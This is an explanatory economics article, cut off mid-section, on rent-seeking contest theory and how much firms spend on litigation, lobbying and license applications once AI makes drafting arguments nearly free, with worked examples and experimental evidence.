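# Rent-seeking contests and litigation when AI makes adversarial effort nearly free

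## Rents, contests and how they are modelled

In economics, a contest is a game in which parties spend effort they cannot recover to raise their chance, or their share, of a prize. Lawsuits, lobbying campaigns and the struggle between attackers and defenders of computer systems are all contests. AI has made much of this effort very cheap. Economists can use contest theory to work out whether the parties will then spend less, the same or more, and whether different parties will win.

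Suppose firm A claims that firm B owes it $100,000 under a contract, and B disagrees. They go to court, and each firm spends $25,000 on lawyers, which it can't recover whatever the verdict. The verdict determines whether $100,000 moves from B to A, but either way the two firms together end up with $50,000 less than they started with. The lawyers receive that money, so the loss to society is what they could have produced in the time they spent on the case.

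### Rents and the cost of competing for them

The $100,000 is a rent, a gain that goes to whoever wins it and does not depend on producing anything new. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, describe a rent as a "privileged benefit" and name government as the main source, through protective tariffs, for example. Economists also use the word more broadly, for any receipt above what the same resources could earn elsewhere, and in that sense an inventor's profit is a rent too. Zywicki recounts in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law* that James Buchanan distinguished profit seeking from rent seeking by their results. People pursue gain in the same way in both, but doing so in a competitive market brings new or better products, while lobbying for a tariff uses up resources and gives consumers nothing in return.

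Gordon Tullock set out the cost of rent-seeking in 1967, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (reprinted in 2008). Economists had tried to measure the harm from monopolies and tariffs and had found very little. Tullock (2003) recalled in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* that the two estimates for monopoly in the United States were 0.01 and 0.07 per cent of national product. These estimates counted the sales that high prices prevented but left out the extra money customers paid to the monopolist, on the ground that a transfer does not make society poorer.

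Tullock replied that firms spend money to get such transfers. A firm will invest $99 in driving out its rivals if that wins it a monopoly worth $100. The fight uses up $99 of resources, but the firm's accounts show a profit of only $1, so a statistician who looks at them will conclude that the monopoly hardly matters.

Theft is a starker example. When a thief takes $100, the $100 still exists, but the thief's hours of planning and the resources the victim spent on locks are gone. Hillman and Long stress that would-be thieves use up resources before anyone knows which of them will succeed, so the loss comes before the transfer and in addition to it. Anne Krueger named this behaviour "rent seeking" in 1974, in a paper about import licences in India and Turkey.

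Rent dissipation is total spending by all contestants as a share of the value of the prize. In the dispute between A and B, it is $50,000 out of $100,000, or 50 per cent. Early writers, including Tullock and Krueger, assumed it would be 100 per cent because people would keep joining the competition until nothing was left to gain. Tullock later doubted this because he saw much less rent seeking than he would have expected from the size of the available rents. Dissipation is hard to measure directly because outsiders can seldom observe what contestants spend and, as Hillman and Long add, winners tend to credit their success to their own competence. This is one reason economists turned to models, starting with one Tullock published in 1980.

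### The contest success function

A contest model consists of contestants, a prize, the efforts each contestant can choose, the costs of those efforts, and a rule that turns efforts into chances of winning. Corchón's *The theory of contests* sets out these elements and applies them to lawsuits, lobbying, wars and competitions for research grants. Lobbying may end in a compromise, in which case each side's "chance" represents how far the final policy favours it.

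Write V for the value of the prize, here $100,000. Write x1 for firm A's effort and x2 for firm B's, measured in pages of legal argument. (Effort can take other forms. In *Search Contests* (2026) it is a number of paid draws in search of a good result.) The unit cost of effort, c, is what one more page costs the firm that files it. Say that c is $500, so that $25,000 buys 50 pages. The rule that turns pages into chances is the contest success function, and Tullock's version gives firm A the probability

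p1 = x1^r / (x1^r + x2^r)

of winning, with the remainder going to firm B. When r equals 1, this is a lottery in which each page is a ticket. If A files 60 pages and B files 20, A holds three quarters of the tickets and wins with a probability of 75 per cent.

The exponent r, called the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. With the same 60 pages against 20, A's chance is 63 per cent if r is one half and 90 per cent if r is 2. At r = 0, each firm has an even chance regardless of effort. As r grows without limit, the contest approaches an auction in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins.

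Only the ratio of efforts matters in this formula. If A files 600 pages and B files 200, A's chance is still 75 per cent. Much of what the theory predicts about cheap effort follows from this property. Corchón reports a proof by the economist Stergios Skaperdas that, given a handful of conditions, Tullock's formula is the only one that does not depend on the units of effort (hours or minutes, say). Most of the conditions are mild, for instance that more effort always helps. Corchón disputes the condition that removing a contestant leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. This condition makes no difference in a lawsuit between two firms, but it might matter when many groups lobby over the same bill. The formula also behaves strangely near zero effort. If B files nothing, A is certain to win by filing a single page.

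The usual way to predict how many pages each firm will file is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices such that neither firm could do better by changing only its own. With r = 1, the equilibrium is 50 pages each. If both file 50 pages, A has an even chance of $100,000, worth $50,000 on average, and spends $25,000, so its expected gain is $25,000. If A filed 70 pages instead, its chance would rise to 58 per cent, but the extra pages would cost more than they brought in, and its expected gain would fall to about $23,300. If it filed 30, its expected gain would be $22,500. The same sums apply to B, which is trying to keep the $100,000 that A is trying to get. Parisi, Luppi and Guerra (2017), in *Gordon Tullock and the Virginia School of Law and Economics*, give the general result that each side in this kind of lawsuit spends a quarter of what is at stake.

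Both firms would prefer to file five pages each instead of 50, since their chances would be the same and each would save $22,500. But if B filed only five, A could file 27 and raise its expected gain from $47,500 to about $70,900, and B knows this. Unless they can bind each other to the lower number, both file 50 pages.

The calculation assumes that each firm knows what the other stands to gain, that both choose at the same time, and that they care only about average winnings. Real litigants often meet none of these conditions. The model is still useful for seeing which way outcomes move when a price changes, and economists use it to study three questions.

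- How much do the contestants spend in total? Here the answer is $50,000.
- Who takes part? Firm A expects to gain $25,000 from suing, before it pays any entry cost, F, which is the fixed cost of taking part at all. If F were $30,000, it would not sue.
- Who wins? Two equal firms have even chances, but a firm that can produce pages more cheaply than its opponent will file more of them and win more often.

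These need separate answers. Cheaper effort could leave spending in each lawsuit exactly where it was and still bring many more lawsuits.

### Why persuasion fits the formula

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) show in *Persuasion as a Contest* that Tullock's formula, which treats a contest as a lottery, can arise even when a judge decides a case by weighing the evidence.

In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, the judge starts with a prior belief about how likely the plaintiff is to be right. Each side puts effort into obtaining a piece of evidence, and more effort yields stronger evidence. The judge compares the two pieces by taking the ratio of their strengths and raising it to a power r, which reflects how sensitive the judge is to evidence. This step is borrowed from experiments on perception, in which people's sense of brightness or loudness follows a power law. The judge then updates the prior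 belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If the judge starts out neutral and the strength of evidence is proportional to effort, the updated belief that the plaintiff is right is x1^r / (x1^r + x2^r), where x1 is the plaintiff's effort and x2 is the defendant's.

The court must turn that belief into a verdict. Suppose the judge finds for A whenever A's case seems more likely than not. If both firms knew the judge's prior belief, they could calculate who would win, and the contest would be an auction won by the side whose evidence was strong enough given that belief. In practice they do not know it. Suppose A's evidence is three times as strong as B's. The judge will then find for A unless the prior belief in A's case was below 25 per cent. If the firms regard every prior belief from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, A's chance of winning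 is 75 per cent, the same as in the lottery. The outcome is random only because the firms do not know the judge's prior belief.

I think the weakest part of this derivation is the judge's innocence.

In Skaperdas and Vaidya's derivation, the judge takes the evidence at face value, ignoring how much each side spent and how it found the evidence. They accept that the side that spends more can therefore mislead the court. They defend the assumption as a fair approximation for juries, voters and consumers, citing psychological research in which audiences pay little attention to who produced a message and why. But a judge who knew that pages of evidence had become easy to produce might well give them less weight, and the derivation does not account for this.

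The ratio form also depends on how evidence is produced. Skaperdas and Vaidya consider a second case, in which each side either finds a useful piece of evidence or does not, and effort raises the probability of finding it. Under some further symmetry conditions, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' probabilities of finding evidence. Since no probability can exceed 100 per cent, more effort eventually stops helping. This model may better describe a dispute that depends on a single document. In *Contested Persuasion*, Skaperdas and Vaidya apply their approach to lobbying of legislatures, executives and courts.

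*Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) treats any situation as conflict if each side pays for inputs and these are "adversarially combined against one another". This covers both lawsuits and wars. In a factory, by contrast, labour and machines work together, and more of either means more output. In a lawsuit between A and B, the fiftieth page A files is useful to A largely because it offsets one of B's.

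### What the model leaves out

If firm B really does owe the money, A's lawyers are not only fighting over a transfer but also helping the court reach the right answer. Zywicki explains that this benefits people outside the case too. They can learn from accurate verdicts how the law will treat them, and firms that can rely on courts to enforce contracts need fewer costly safeguards of their own. Some of the $50,000 may therefore not have been wasted.

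Skaperdas and Vaidya allow for truth in one way, by giving the side that is in the right stronger evidence for the same effort. If its evidence is twice as strong, it wins two times out of three before a neutral judge, with r = 1 and equal effort. Those odds are the same whether each side files five pages or 50, because only the ratio counts. The formula therefore excludes by assumption the main claim that defenders of adversarial courts would want to make, that a harder-fought case is better decided.

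Effort can also make decisions worse. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that litigation and lobbying help to uncover the truth, but that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used lobbying to spread misinformation, so they mostly avoid judging the welfare effects of non-violent conflict. Parisi and colleagues cite the legal scholar Richard Posner's similar point that rival parties at trial may produce too much evidence or too little. Rent dissipation therefore measures what contestants spend, and the loss to society could be smaller or larger than that.

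### What "nearly free" means

AI has cut the price of drafting arguments, searching through documents or case law, and probing computer systems for weaknesses. In the model, this is a fall in c. If the cost of a page falls from $500 to $5, firm A's 50 pages cost $250 instead of $25,000.

Other costs have not fallen in the same way. A court's filing fee, which is part of the entry cost F, is the same however the plaintiff drafted the complaint. Cheap drafting does lower F where producing the first document was the obstacle, as it often is for a person without a lawyer. Liability also remains, since a lawyer must answer for filing a false citation and someone who breaks into a network still risks prosecution. A careful firm will therefore pay someone to check each page, and that person's time may make up most of what is left of c.

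The reading cost, k, is the cost to a judge, official or reviewer of dealing with one unit of the contestants' effort. The contestants do not pay it, so they do not take it into account. At ten minutes a page, a judge needs nearly 17 hours to read the 100 pages that A and B file between them, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Effort in this model can be nearly free but not completely free. If c were zero, each firm could always improve its chances by adding another page at no cost, so the contest would have no equilibrium.

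## Total spending when effort becomes cheaper for everyone

If the price of a page of legal argument falls from $500 to $5, firms A and B in the standard contest model spend as much as before and file a hundred times as many pages. This constant-spending result requires assumptions that many real contests do not meet. Depending on which assumption fails, cheaper effort can raise total spending or cut it to almost nothing.

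### Why the unit cost cancels out

Let n identical firms compete for a prize worth V, each paying c per page. Firm i's expected gain is

V · x_i^r / (x_1^r + … + x_n^r) − c · x_i.

Write p_i for firm i's chance of winning. Differentiating the contest success function shows that one more page raises this chance by r · p_i(1 − p_i) / x_i. The firm keeps adding pages until the last one is worth only what it costs:

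r · V · p_i(1 − p_i) / x_i = c.

In a symmetric equilibrium every firm files the same number of pages and wins with probability 1/n. Putting 1/n in place of p_i gives

x = r(n − 1)V / (n²c)

pages each. There are n firms and each pays c per page, so total spending is

n · c · x = r(n − 1)V / n,

and c has dropped out. In the dispute between A and B, where V is $100,000, n is 2 and r is 1, each firm files 50 pages at $500 or 5,000 pages at $5. It spends $25,000 both times.

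This is because the chance of winning depends only on the ratio of efforts. If both sides start with the same number of pages and A adds 1 per cent, its chance of winning rises by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $250, whether they started with 50 pages or 5,000. A therefore keeps adding pages until another 1 per cent would cost $250, which happens when its total bill is $25,000, whatever the price of a page.

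The result can also be shown without calculus. When both firms pay the same price per page, the ratio of their pages equals the ratio of their bills. In effect, each firm chooses how many dollars to spend, and c does not affect that choice. This argument applies to any rule in which only the ratio of pages matters, including Tullock's.

The firms can't keep the saving, for the same reason that they couldn't hold to five pages each at the old price. If both still filed 50 pages at $5 a page, A could raise its expected gain from $49,750 to $90,250 by filing 950 pages, its best reply. B's best reply to 950 pages is about 3,400, A's reply to that is about 4,850, and B's next reply is within two pages of 5,000. Each firm then expects to gain $25,000, the same as before prices fell, and the judge has 10,000 pages to read instead of 100.

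The result assumes that the price falls equally for both firms and that nobody else joins in. It also requires r to be at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two firms, because above that level the firms would lose money on average at the efforts the formula gives. The result describes the outcome after both firms have adjusted. Before then, a firm that keeps writing briefs of the usual length will save money as long as its opponent does the same.

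### Contests that the highest effort always wins

As r grows, Tullock's contest approaches an all-pay auction. If A and B planned to spend the same known amount, either could win by adding a page. If A planned to spend more than B, B would do better to spend nothing, and A could then cut back to a single page. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so each firm has to make its spending unpredictable.

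In equilibrium each firm picks its spending at random, with every amount from zero to $100,000 equally likely. If B does this, A wins 30 per cent of the time by spending $30,000 and 80 per cent of the time by spending $80,000. A breaks even on average whatever it spends up to $100,000, so it has no reason to change. Each firm spends $50,000 on average, so the two together spend an average of $100,000, which is full rent dissipation. The total in any one case can range from zero to $200,000. The price of a page affects only how many pages each firm produces, which is up to 200 at $500 a page and up to 20,000 at $5.

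*Search Contests* derives the same total from a different model. Players pay for one draw after another, as a litigant might pay to interview possible expert witnesses, and the player with the best result wins. Each player stops at the first result above some cutoff. A result exactly at the cutoff is worthless, because every rival holds out for something better. Players therefore set the cutoff where one more draw has no net value either, because its expected benefit just equals its price.

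This condition sets the chance that a draw passes the cutoff at nc/V. Each player therefore makes V/(nc) draws on average and pays V/n for them, so all the players together spend V. With two players and a prize of $100,000, each makes an average of 100 draws at $500 each or 10,000 draws at $5 each, and spends $50,000 on average either way. Spending is also the same whether good results are common or rare, because players accept a lower standard when good results are rare and search for just as long.

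In both of these contests, a fall in c does not change total spending, which stays at twice the level in the lottery. Neither side expects to gain from taking part.

### Disputes too expensive to fight over

Under Tullock's formula, a firm with one page is certain to beat a firm with none, so the firms always put some effort into a dispute. But most real disputes have an outcome even when nobody makes an effort, because the judge decides on the complaint alone or the law stays as it is.

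One way to allow for this is to give each side a fixed weight, a, as if it had a pages to its credit before it began:

p1 = (x1 + a) / (x1 + x2 + 2a).

Amegashie (2006), in *A contest success function with a tractable noise parameter*, proposed a function of this kind for studying how far luck, as opposed to effort, affects behaviour in contests. What follows is an original calculation from the formula and not a result from Amegashie's paper. At equal efforts, one more page is worth V / (4(x + a)). Setting this equal to c gives V/(4c) − a pages for each firm, and spending of

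V/4 − ca

each. Now c matters. Suppose a is 40. At $500 a page, each firm files only 10 pages and spends $5,000. At $5 it files 4,960 pages and spends $24,800. Total spending rises from $10,000 to $49,600, almost the full amount in the original lottery. Above $625 a page, neither firm spends anything and they leave the outcome to chance.

By the same calculation, disputes over prizes worth between $800 and $80,000 change most, because firms fight over them when a page costs $5 but not when it costs $500.

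How much this exception matters depends on whether a stays at 40. The parameter a measures, in pages, the influence on the judge of everything other than the parties' efforts. If judges who now receive thousands of pages give each page a hundredth of the weight they used to, a rises to 4,000, ca returns to $20,000, and each firm goes back to spending $5,000. The exception also matters little when a is small. If a is 1, each firm's spending rises only from $24,500 to $24,995.

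A sharper version of the same switch appears when the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed the formula

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(h(x2 − x1))),

where h measures how much each page of lead counts. Hirshleifer's complaint about the ratio formula was that it rules out both peace and surrender, although both happen. With the difference formula, a side that makes no effort keeps some chance of success. Hirshleifer thought this fitted conflicts in which information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted, and he had lawsuits and political campaigns in mind as well as wars.

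When both sides make equal efforts, one more page is worth hV/4 to each. If this is no more than the unit cost c, neither side makes any effort. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize V is 100, c is 1 and h is 0.04, so hV/4 equals c, and each side has an expected payoff of 50 with no effort.

In the contract dispute, let h be 0.01 (these numbers are again an original calculation). The first page is worth $250, so at $500 a page neither firm files anything, and at $5 both want to. If B files nothing, A does best to file about 530 pages, which costs roughly $2,600 and gives it a 99.5 per cent chance of winning. B's best reply is to file 530 pages more than A, and A's is to file 530 more than that. This continues until one firm has filed about 19,400 pages. Outdoing it would then cost about as much as the prize is worth, so the other firm does better to file nothing. The leader then no longer needs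 19,400 pages, and the cycle starts again.

Because no pair of fixed choices is stable, the firms randomise. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, proves that contests of this type always have exactly one equilibrium. Ewerhart and Sun (2018), in *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest*, show that equal rivals choose at random from a finite list of amounts, one of which is zero. When c falls from $500 to $5, each dollar by which one firm outspends the other counts for a hundred times as much. The contest becomes more like an all-pay auction, which Ewerhart treats as the limiting case where chance plays no part. Total spending then rises from zero towards $100,000. Ewerhart similarly identifies advances in weaponry as an important driver of military conflict and, less often, of its resolution.

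The difference formula is less convincing over such a large range of effort. It gives a 100-page lead the same value whether the totals are 100 and 0 or 5,100 and 5,000. Ewerhart notes that several economists have modified the formula because it handles changes in scale poorly, and a hundredfold fall in the price of a page is such a change. The formula's prediction that parties will switch from peace to fighting seems more credible than its prediction of how large the fight will be, because the switch depends only on the value of the first page. Where parties now leave disputes alone because a page costs more than it is worth, spending starts at zero and can only rise.

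### Rising costs and decisiveness

In the basic model, every page costs the same. Human effort often becomes more expensive per hour as a firm uses more of it, because the extra hours require overtime or hiring at short notice. The price of computing time is comparatively flat. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) point out that contestants produce effort from inputs they buy. If AI replaces some of those inputs, it can change the shape of the cost curve as well as its height.

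Suppose x pages cost c · x^m. With m = 1, every page costs the same. With m = 2, twice as many pages cost four times as much. Repeating the earlier derivation (an original extension of it) gives total spending for two firms of

rV / (2m).

Once more c cancels, so making every page cheaper in the same proportion leaves total spending unchanged. But moving from m = 2 to m = 1 doubles it, from $25,000 to $50,000. When m is 2, adding 1 per cent to the pages adds 2 per cent to the bill, so each firm stops at half the bill it would run up if m were 1. Rising costs per page therefore limit spending, and AI may weaken that limit. How far it does so depends on how much human work remains. If a partner still has to check every page, m stays above 1 because extra pages take up the partner's evenings and weekends.

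Greater decisiveness (r) raises total spending, the opposite of the effect of m. With two firms and a flat price, total spending is rV/2 for any r up to 2, so it is $25,000 if r is 0.5 and $75,000 if r is 1.5. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's courtroom model, r is the judge's sensitivity to evidence, and AI could raise or lower it. Judges with good search tools might pick out the stronger case more reliably, which would raise r. Or every brief might become so polished that effort no longer shows, and judges might start discounting volume, which would lower r.

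Experiments support the effect of r. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that participants put in less effort when luck plays a larger part in the result, both in Tullock contests and in tournaments where the best performer wins a prize. However, the effects of r and m would be hard to separate using spending data, because they affect the total only through the ratio r/m. A rise in legal spending after AI arrived could mean that courts had become more discerning or that lawyers were no longer limited by their working hours.

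### When more effort stops helping

Cheaper effort lowers spending if the amount of useful effort is limited. In a dispute over one contract clause, for example, a firm may soon run out of relevant cases to cite.

Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, offer a formula that can represent this. They study contests in which one side's lead may blunt the other's effort or sharpen it. They show that Tullock's formula always has the blunting effect, and argue that several familiar conclusions of contest theory come from this feature and do not hold for contests in general. In the neutral version of their formula, the value of a firm's next page depends only on how many pages it has already filed. With numbers chosen to suit the contract dispute, this version is

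p1 = 1/2 + (x1 − x2)(0.01 − 0.00005(x1 + x2)).

The first page adds one percentage point to a firm's chance, each later page adds slightly less, and the hundredth adds practically nothing. At $500 a page, each firm files 50 pages and spends $25,000, as in the lottery. At $5 it files 99.5 pages and spends about $500. Total spending drops from $50,000 to about $1,000, and the firms keep the difference. (The numbers are an original calculation. Sorokin and Matros do not study a fall in the cost of legal argument.)

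A limit on the number of attempts works in much the same way. In a second model in *Search Contests*, each player can make up to a fixed number of draws and submits the best one. The limit keeps the players from competing away the whole prize. The model's equilibrium condition gives the following figures (again an original calculation) for two players, a prize of $100,000 and a limit of 100 draws each. At $500 a draw, each player makes about 55 draws on average and spends $27,600. At $5, each makes about 95 and spends $475. With unlimited draws, each would have spent $50,000 at either price.

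The argument for constant spending therefore assumes that each side can always do something more to improve its chances relative to the opponent's. This is plausible for general argument and for searches through large bodies of evidence, but much less so for a dispute that depends on one signature.

### Disputes with several rounds

A lawsuit may involve motions, a trial and appeals. Apple and Samsung fought over patents in several countries from 2011 to 2018. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses that case as an example of a contest made up of successive battles, in which the history of wins and losses determines who gets the prize.

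They prove that total spending stays below the value of the prize in any such contest that can end after a finite number of battles. Their upper limit is

(1 − φ^L)V,

where L is the smallest number of battles in which someone can win overall, and φ is the fraction of the stake that each side expects to keep from a single even battle. For the lottery φ is one quarter, so the limit is 75 per cent of the prize with one battle and about 94 per cent when a side must win at least two.

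Actual spending can be well below this limit. Suppose A and B play up to three rounds, each with r = 1, and the first to win two gets the $100,000. The figures here are an original calculation using the model of Deng and colleagues. The two firms spend about $32,800 in total on the first round. If A wins it, winning the second round would give A $100,000, while losing would lead to an even third round worth $25,000 to each firm. The second round is therefore worth $75,000 to A but only $25,000 to B, which gets nothing if it loses. They spend $18,750 in total on this round. B wins it one time in four, and they then spend another $50,000 on the third. Total spending averages about $64,100, compared with $50,000 for a single round.

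Economists call B's retreat in the second round the discouragement effect. Deng and colleagues find that it persists however long the contest becomes, as long as the order of past wins doesn't matter. One of their examples is the tug-of-war, which is often used to model long lawsuits. A side wins by getting a certain number of rounds ahead. Even if that number grows without limit, total spending falls short of the prize's value by a fixed fraction, because one side eventually builds a lead that the other stops trying to reverse.

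Total spending approaches the full value of the prize when leads are easy to lose. This happens if the winner needs a long run of consecutive victories, so that a single defeat wipes out all progress, or if a tug-of-war with a large winning margin sometimes resets to the start. Deng and colleagues show that almost full dissipation (spending nearly equal to the prize's value) requires "transient dominance", meaning that each side is almost certain to come close to defeat at some point before the contest ends.

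The constant-spending result still holds in these contests. In the main model, only the ratio of efforts matters in each battle, so an equal fall in c leaves spending unchanged in every round. But if cheaper effort led parties to reopen questions that one ruling used to settle, leads would become less secure, which could raise total spending.

### Spending in the laboratory

Economists have tested the lottery contest many times with people playing for money. In the first experiment, by Millner and Pratt in 1989, pairs of participants competed for $8. They spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount of $2 each. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies and found significant overspending in 28. The median excess was 72 per cent, and the excess in those 28 studies ranged from 10 to 256 per cent. In some experiments, participants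 lost money on average.

The median overstates the likely overspending in a two-party dispute, because overspending grows with the number of contestants. In one set of experiments it was 30 per cent with two players, 61 per cent with four and 230 per cent with nine. Sheremeta estimated from the pooled studies that two players, each starting with as much money as the prize is worth, would overspend by about 22 per cent. At that rate, A and B would each spend $30,500 instead of $25,000.

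One explanation is that people make mistakes, and someone with more money can make larger ones. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where equilibrium spending was 22.5 each. Participants who started with 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those who started with 40 spent 21.0. In theory the starting sum should have made no difference, because both amounts were more than enough to cover equilibrium spending. Sheremeta cautions that wealthier participants may instead be more willing to spend.

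Some people also enjoy winning. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40 per cent of participants still paid to compete, and they had tended to spend more when the prize was real. A taste for winning has the same effect as a larger V. Spending is higher at any unit cost, but it still does not change with that cost.

The theory predicts changes in spending better than it predicts levels. In data from Sheremeta's 2018 review, almost 80 per cent of participants spent more than the equilibrium amount. But total effort rose with the prize and with the number of contestants, as predicted, and players in multi-round contests eased off as one of them pulled ahead. These results are encouraging because the theory is used here mainly to predict the effect of a change in price. They are only indirect support for the constant-spending result, though, because participants in the standard design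 spend money directly, so the experiments don't show how people would respond if each unit of effort became a hundred times cheaper.

Overspending might shrink if firms let AI systems decide how much effort to make. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare large language models with people in strategic games. In most of them, the models were fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium. In a lawsuit, two models that played the equilibrium would spend $25,000 each, while two that learned to cooperate by holding back could spend far less. As of May 2026, nobody had published a comparison of language models with people in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions.

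## Entry when taking part becomes cheaper

The constant-spending result assumes a fixed number of contestants. But many contests are open to anyone willing to pay the cost of taking part, and AI has cut that cost too. Suppose a government will award a licence worth $100,000 to one of the firms that apply. Each applicant pays an entry cost, F, to learn the rules and prepare a first acceptable application, then decides how many pages of argument to add.

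### How many firms apply

With r = 1, each of n applicants spends (n − 1)V/n² on pages and wins V/n on average. Before the entry cost, its expected gain is therefore

V/n − (n − 1)V/n² = V/n².

This is $25,000 with two applicants, $11,111 with three and $1,000 with ten. Firms keep entering as long as the next one can expect to cover F.

| Entry cost F | Applicants | Spent on pages | Spent on entry | Total |
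|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 1 | almost nothing | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| $25,000 | 2 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| $12,000 | 2 | $50,000 | $24,000 | $74,000 |
| $10,000 | 3 | $66,700 | $30,000 | $96,700 |
| $100 | 31 | $96,800 | $3,100 | $99,900 |

When the entry cost F is $30,000, there is no contest, because a second firm would lose money by applying and the first can win with a one-page application. Once F falls to $25,000, a second firm enters and total spending jumps to the full value of the licence. As F falls further, the total dips because the two firms pay less to enter, then jumps again when a third firm enters at $11,111. Each dip is smaller than the last, and just before the eleventh firm enters, the total is still about $98,300.

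Most of the loss therefore occurs when a second firm finds it worthwhile to compete for a prize that one firm could have taken unopposed. Further cuts in the entry cost, F, mainly add applicants. Cutting F from $10,000 to $100 raises total spending by only $3,200, but the official who awards the licence has to compare 31 applications instead of three. Each applicant's chance of winning falls from one in three to one in 31.

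V/n² does not depend on the unit cost c, so lowering the cost of each page does not by itself attract new contestants. AI attracts them by lowering the cost of producing a first acceptable application.

### Free entry and the value of the prize

Corcoran (1984), in *Long-run equilibrium and total expenditures in rent-seeking*, added entry to Tullock's model and found that total spending equals the prize once newcomers can expect no profit. Tullock had suggested reducing the waste by limiting the number of contestants and by raising the marginal cost of improving one's chances. Corcoran found that raising the marginal cost works only if the number of contestants is also limited, because under open entry new contestants spend whatever the existing ones save.

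This seems to conflict with Hillman and Long, who report that when r is below 1, total spending on effort is less than the prize however many people compete. With r at one half, it cannot exceed $50,000 for the $100,000 licence. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, point out that this total excludes what the contestants paid to enter. When effort counts for less, each firm spends less on it and keeps more of the prize, which attracts more firms. By this report's own calculation, if r were one half and F were $100, 500 firms would apply for the licence, spending $49,900 on pages and $50,000 on entry. Cornes and Hartley prove that as entry costs approach zero, spending on effort and entry uses up almost the whole rent, even if the contestants differ in how effectively they turn money into influence.

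If the entry cost is time spent on a form, it is wasted, but a fee paid to the government is a transfer. Corcoran and Karels (1985), in *Efficient rents 1 rent-seeking behavior in the long-run*, conclude that requiring a licence to compete would cut spending on rent seeking by the amount of the charge. If F in the table were entirely a fee, the waste would be $66,700 when F is $10,000 and $96,800 when F is $100.

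The table also assumes that firms enter one at a time and can see who has already applied. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985), in *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking*, drop this assumption. In their model, each potential contestant enters with some probability, set so that nobody expects to gain. Too many or too few may enter any one contest, but on average their total spending equals the prize.

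Duffy, Matros and Valencia (2022), in *Contests with entry fees*, work out a version in which a fixed group of players decide at the same time whether to enter and how much to spend. If only two firms could apply for the licence, each would enter with a probability p that satisfies

(1 − 3p/4)V = F.

At an entry cost of $70,000, the probability that each firm enters, p, is 40 per cent, and total spending averages $64,000. At $30,000, p is 93 per cent and total spending averages $99,600, although the table shows no contest at that cost. When neither firm can see whether the other has entered, they spend most of the prize's value well before entry becomes cheap. This version seems closer to grant and job applications, where people rarely know who else is applying. The sudden jump in the table suits cases where a rival can see that someone has already claimed the prize.

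In the same version, both firms are certain to enter once F is below $25,000, and any further cut only saves them money. When F is $100, they spend $50,200 between them. Total spending stays near $100,000 only if other firms are ready to enter.

### Entry in the laboratory

Duffy and colleagues tested their predictions on 120 people, who played in groups of two or three for a prize of 100 points. The entry fee took six values between zero and 110 points. Participation fell as the fee rose, as predicted, but fewer people than predicted entered when the fee was low, and more did when it was high. Entrants overspent at every fee. Some of the errors in entry could go in only one direction. For example, when theory predicts that everyone will enter, people can only err by staying out. But more people than predicted also entered in four of the five conditions where theory predicted that some but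 not all would enter.

Other experiments found effects in the same direction. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2020), in *Information Disclosure in Contests with Endogenous Entry*, found that people entered less often when they could earn more by staying out. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012), in *Endogenous entry in contests*, found that larger prizes drew more entrants and more spending. Entrants earned less than people who stayed out when the prize was small and more when it was large, although theory predicts equal earnings.

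Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, found that more people entered when contestants shared the prize in proportion to what they achieved than when the winner took it all, because sharing discouraged weaker contestants less. Lobbying that ends in a compromise might attract extra entrants for the same reason.

### Who was priced out

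Rent dissipation is a poor guide to harm when the cost of entry keeps out people with good claims. If starting a lawsuit costs $50,000, firm A may not sue for the $100,000 that firm B owes it. Then nobody spends anything on lawyers, so measured dissipation is zero, but B keeps A's money. Other firms can see that they could also keep money they owe.

An entry cost sorts claims partly by merit and partly by size. In the earlier courtroom model, the side that is right has evidence twice as strong, and r = 1. By an original calculation, a plaintiff in the right then expects to gain 4/9 of the amount in dispute before entry costs, and a plaintiff in the wrong 1/9. If the entry cost F is $10,000, the first will sue over amounts above $22,500 and the second only over amounts above $90,000. If F is $100, the thresholds fall to $225 and $900. Cheaper entry therefore lets in many small claims that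 deserve a hearing, along with many that don't. The balance depends on how many of each the higher cost had kept out, which the model can't determine.

Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?* similarly argues that AI makes it easier to take part in politics. Government agencies can easily dismiss general comments, and most people lack the time to learn the details and write specific ones. AI lets them write specific comments. The essay also mentions that Brazil's courts face a growing number of cases filed with AI help, though the increase alone doesn't show whether the new claims have merit.

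The same thresholds determine what a judge can infer from the filing of a lawsuit. Suppose someone sues for $50,000. If F is $10,000, the judge can infer that the plaintiff has a strong case, since a plaintiff in the wrong would not have sued. If F is $100, both kinds of plaintiff sue, so the judge learns nothing from the filing.

### What costly applications used to reveal

Economists call an action a signal if it takes less money or effort for people with some hidden quality, so others can infer the quality from the action. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, with education as the main example.

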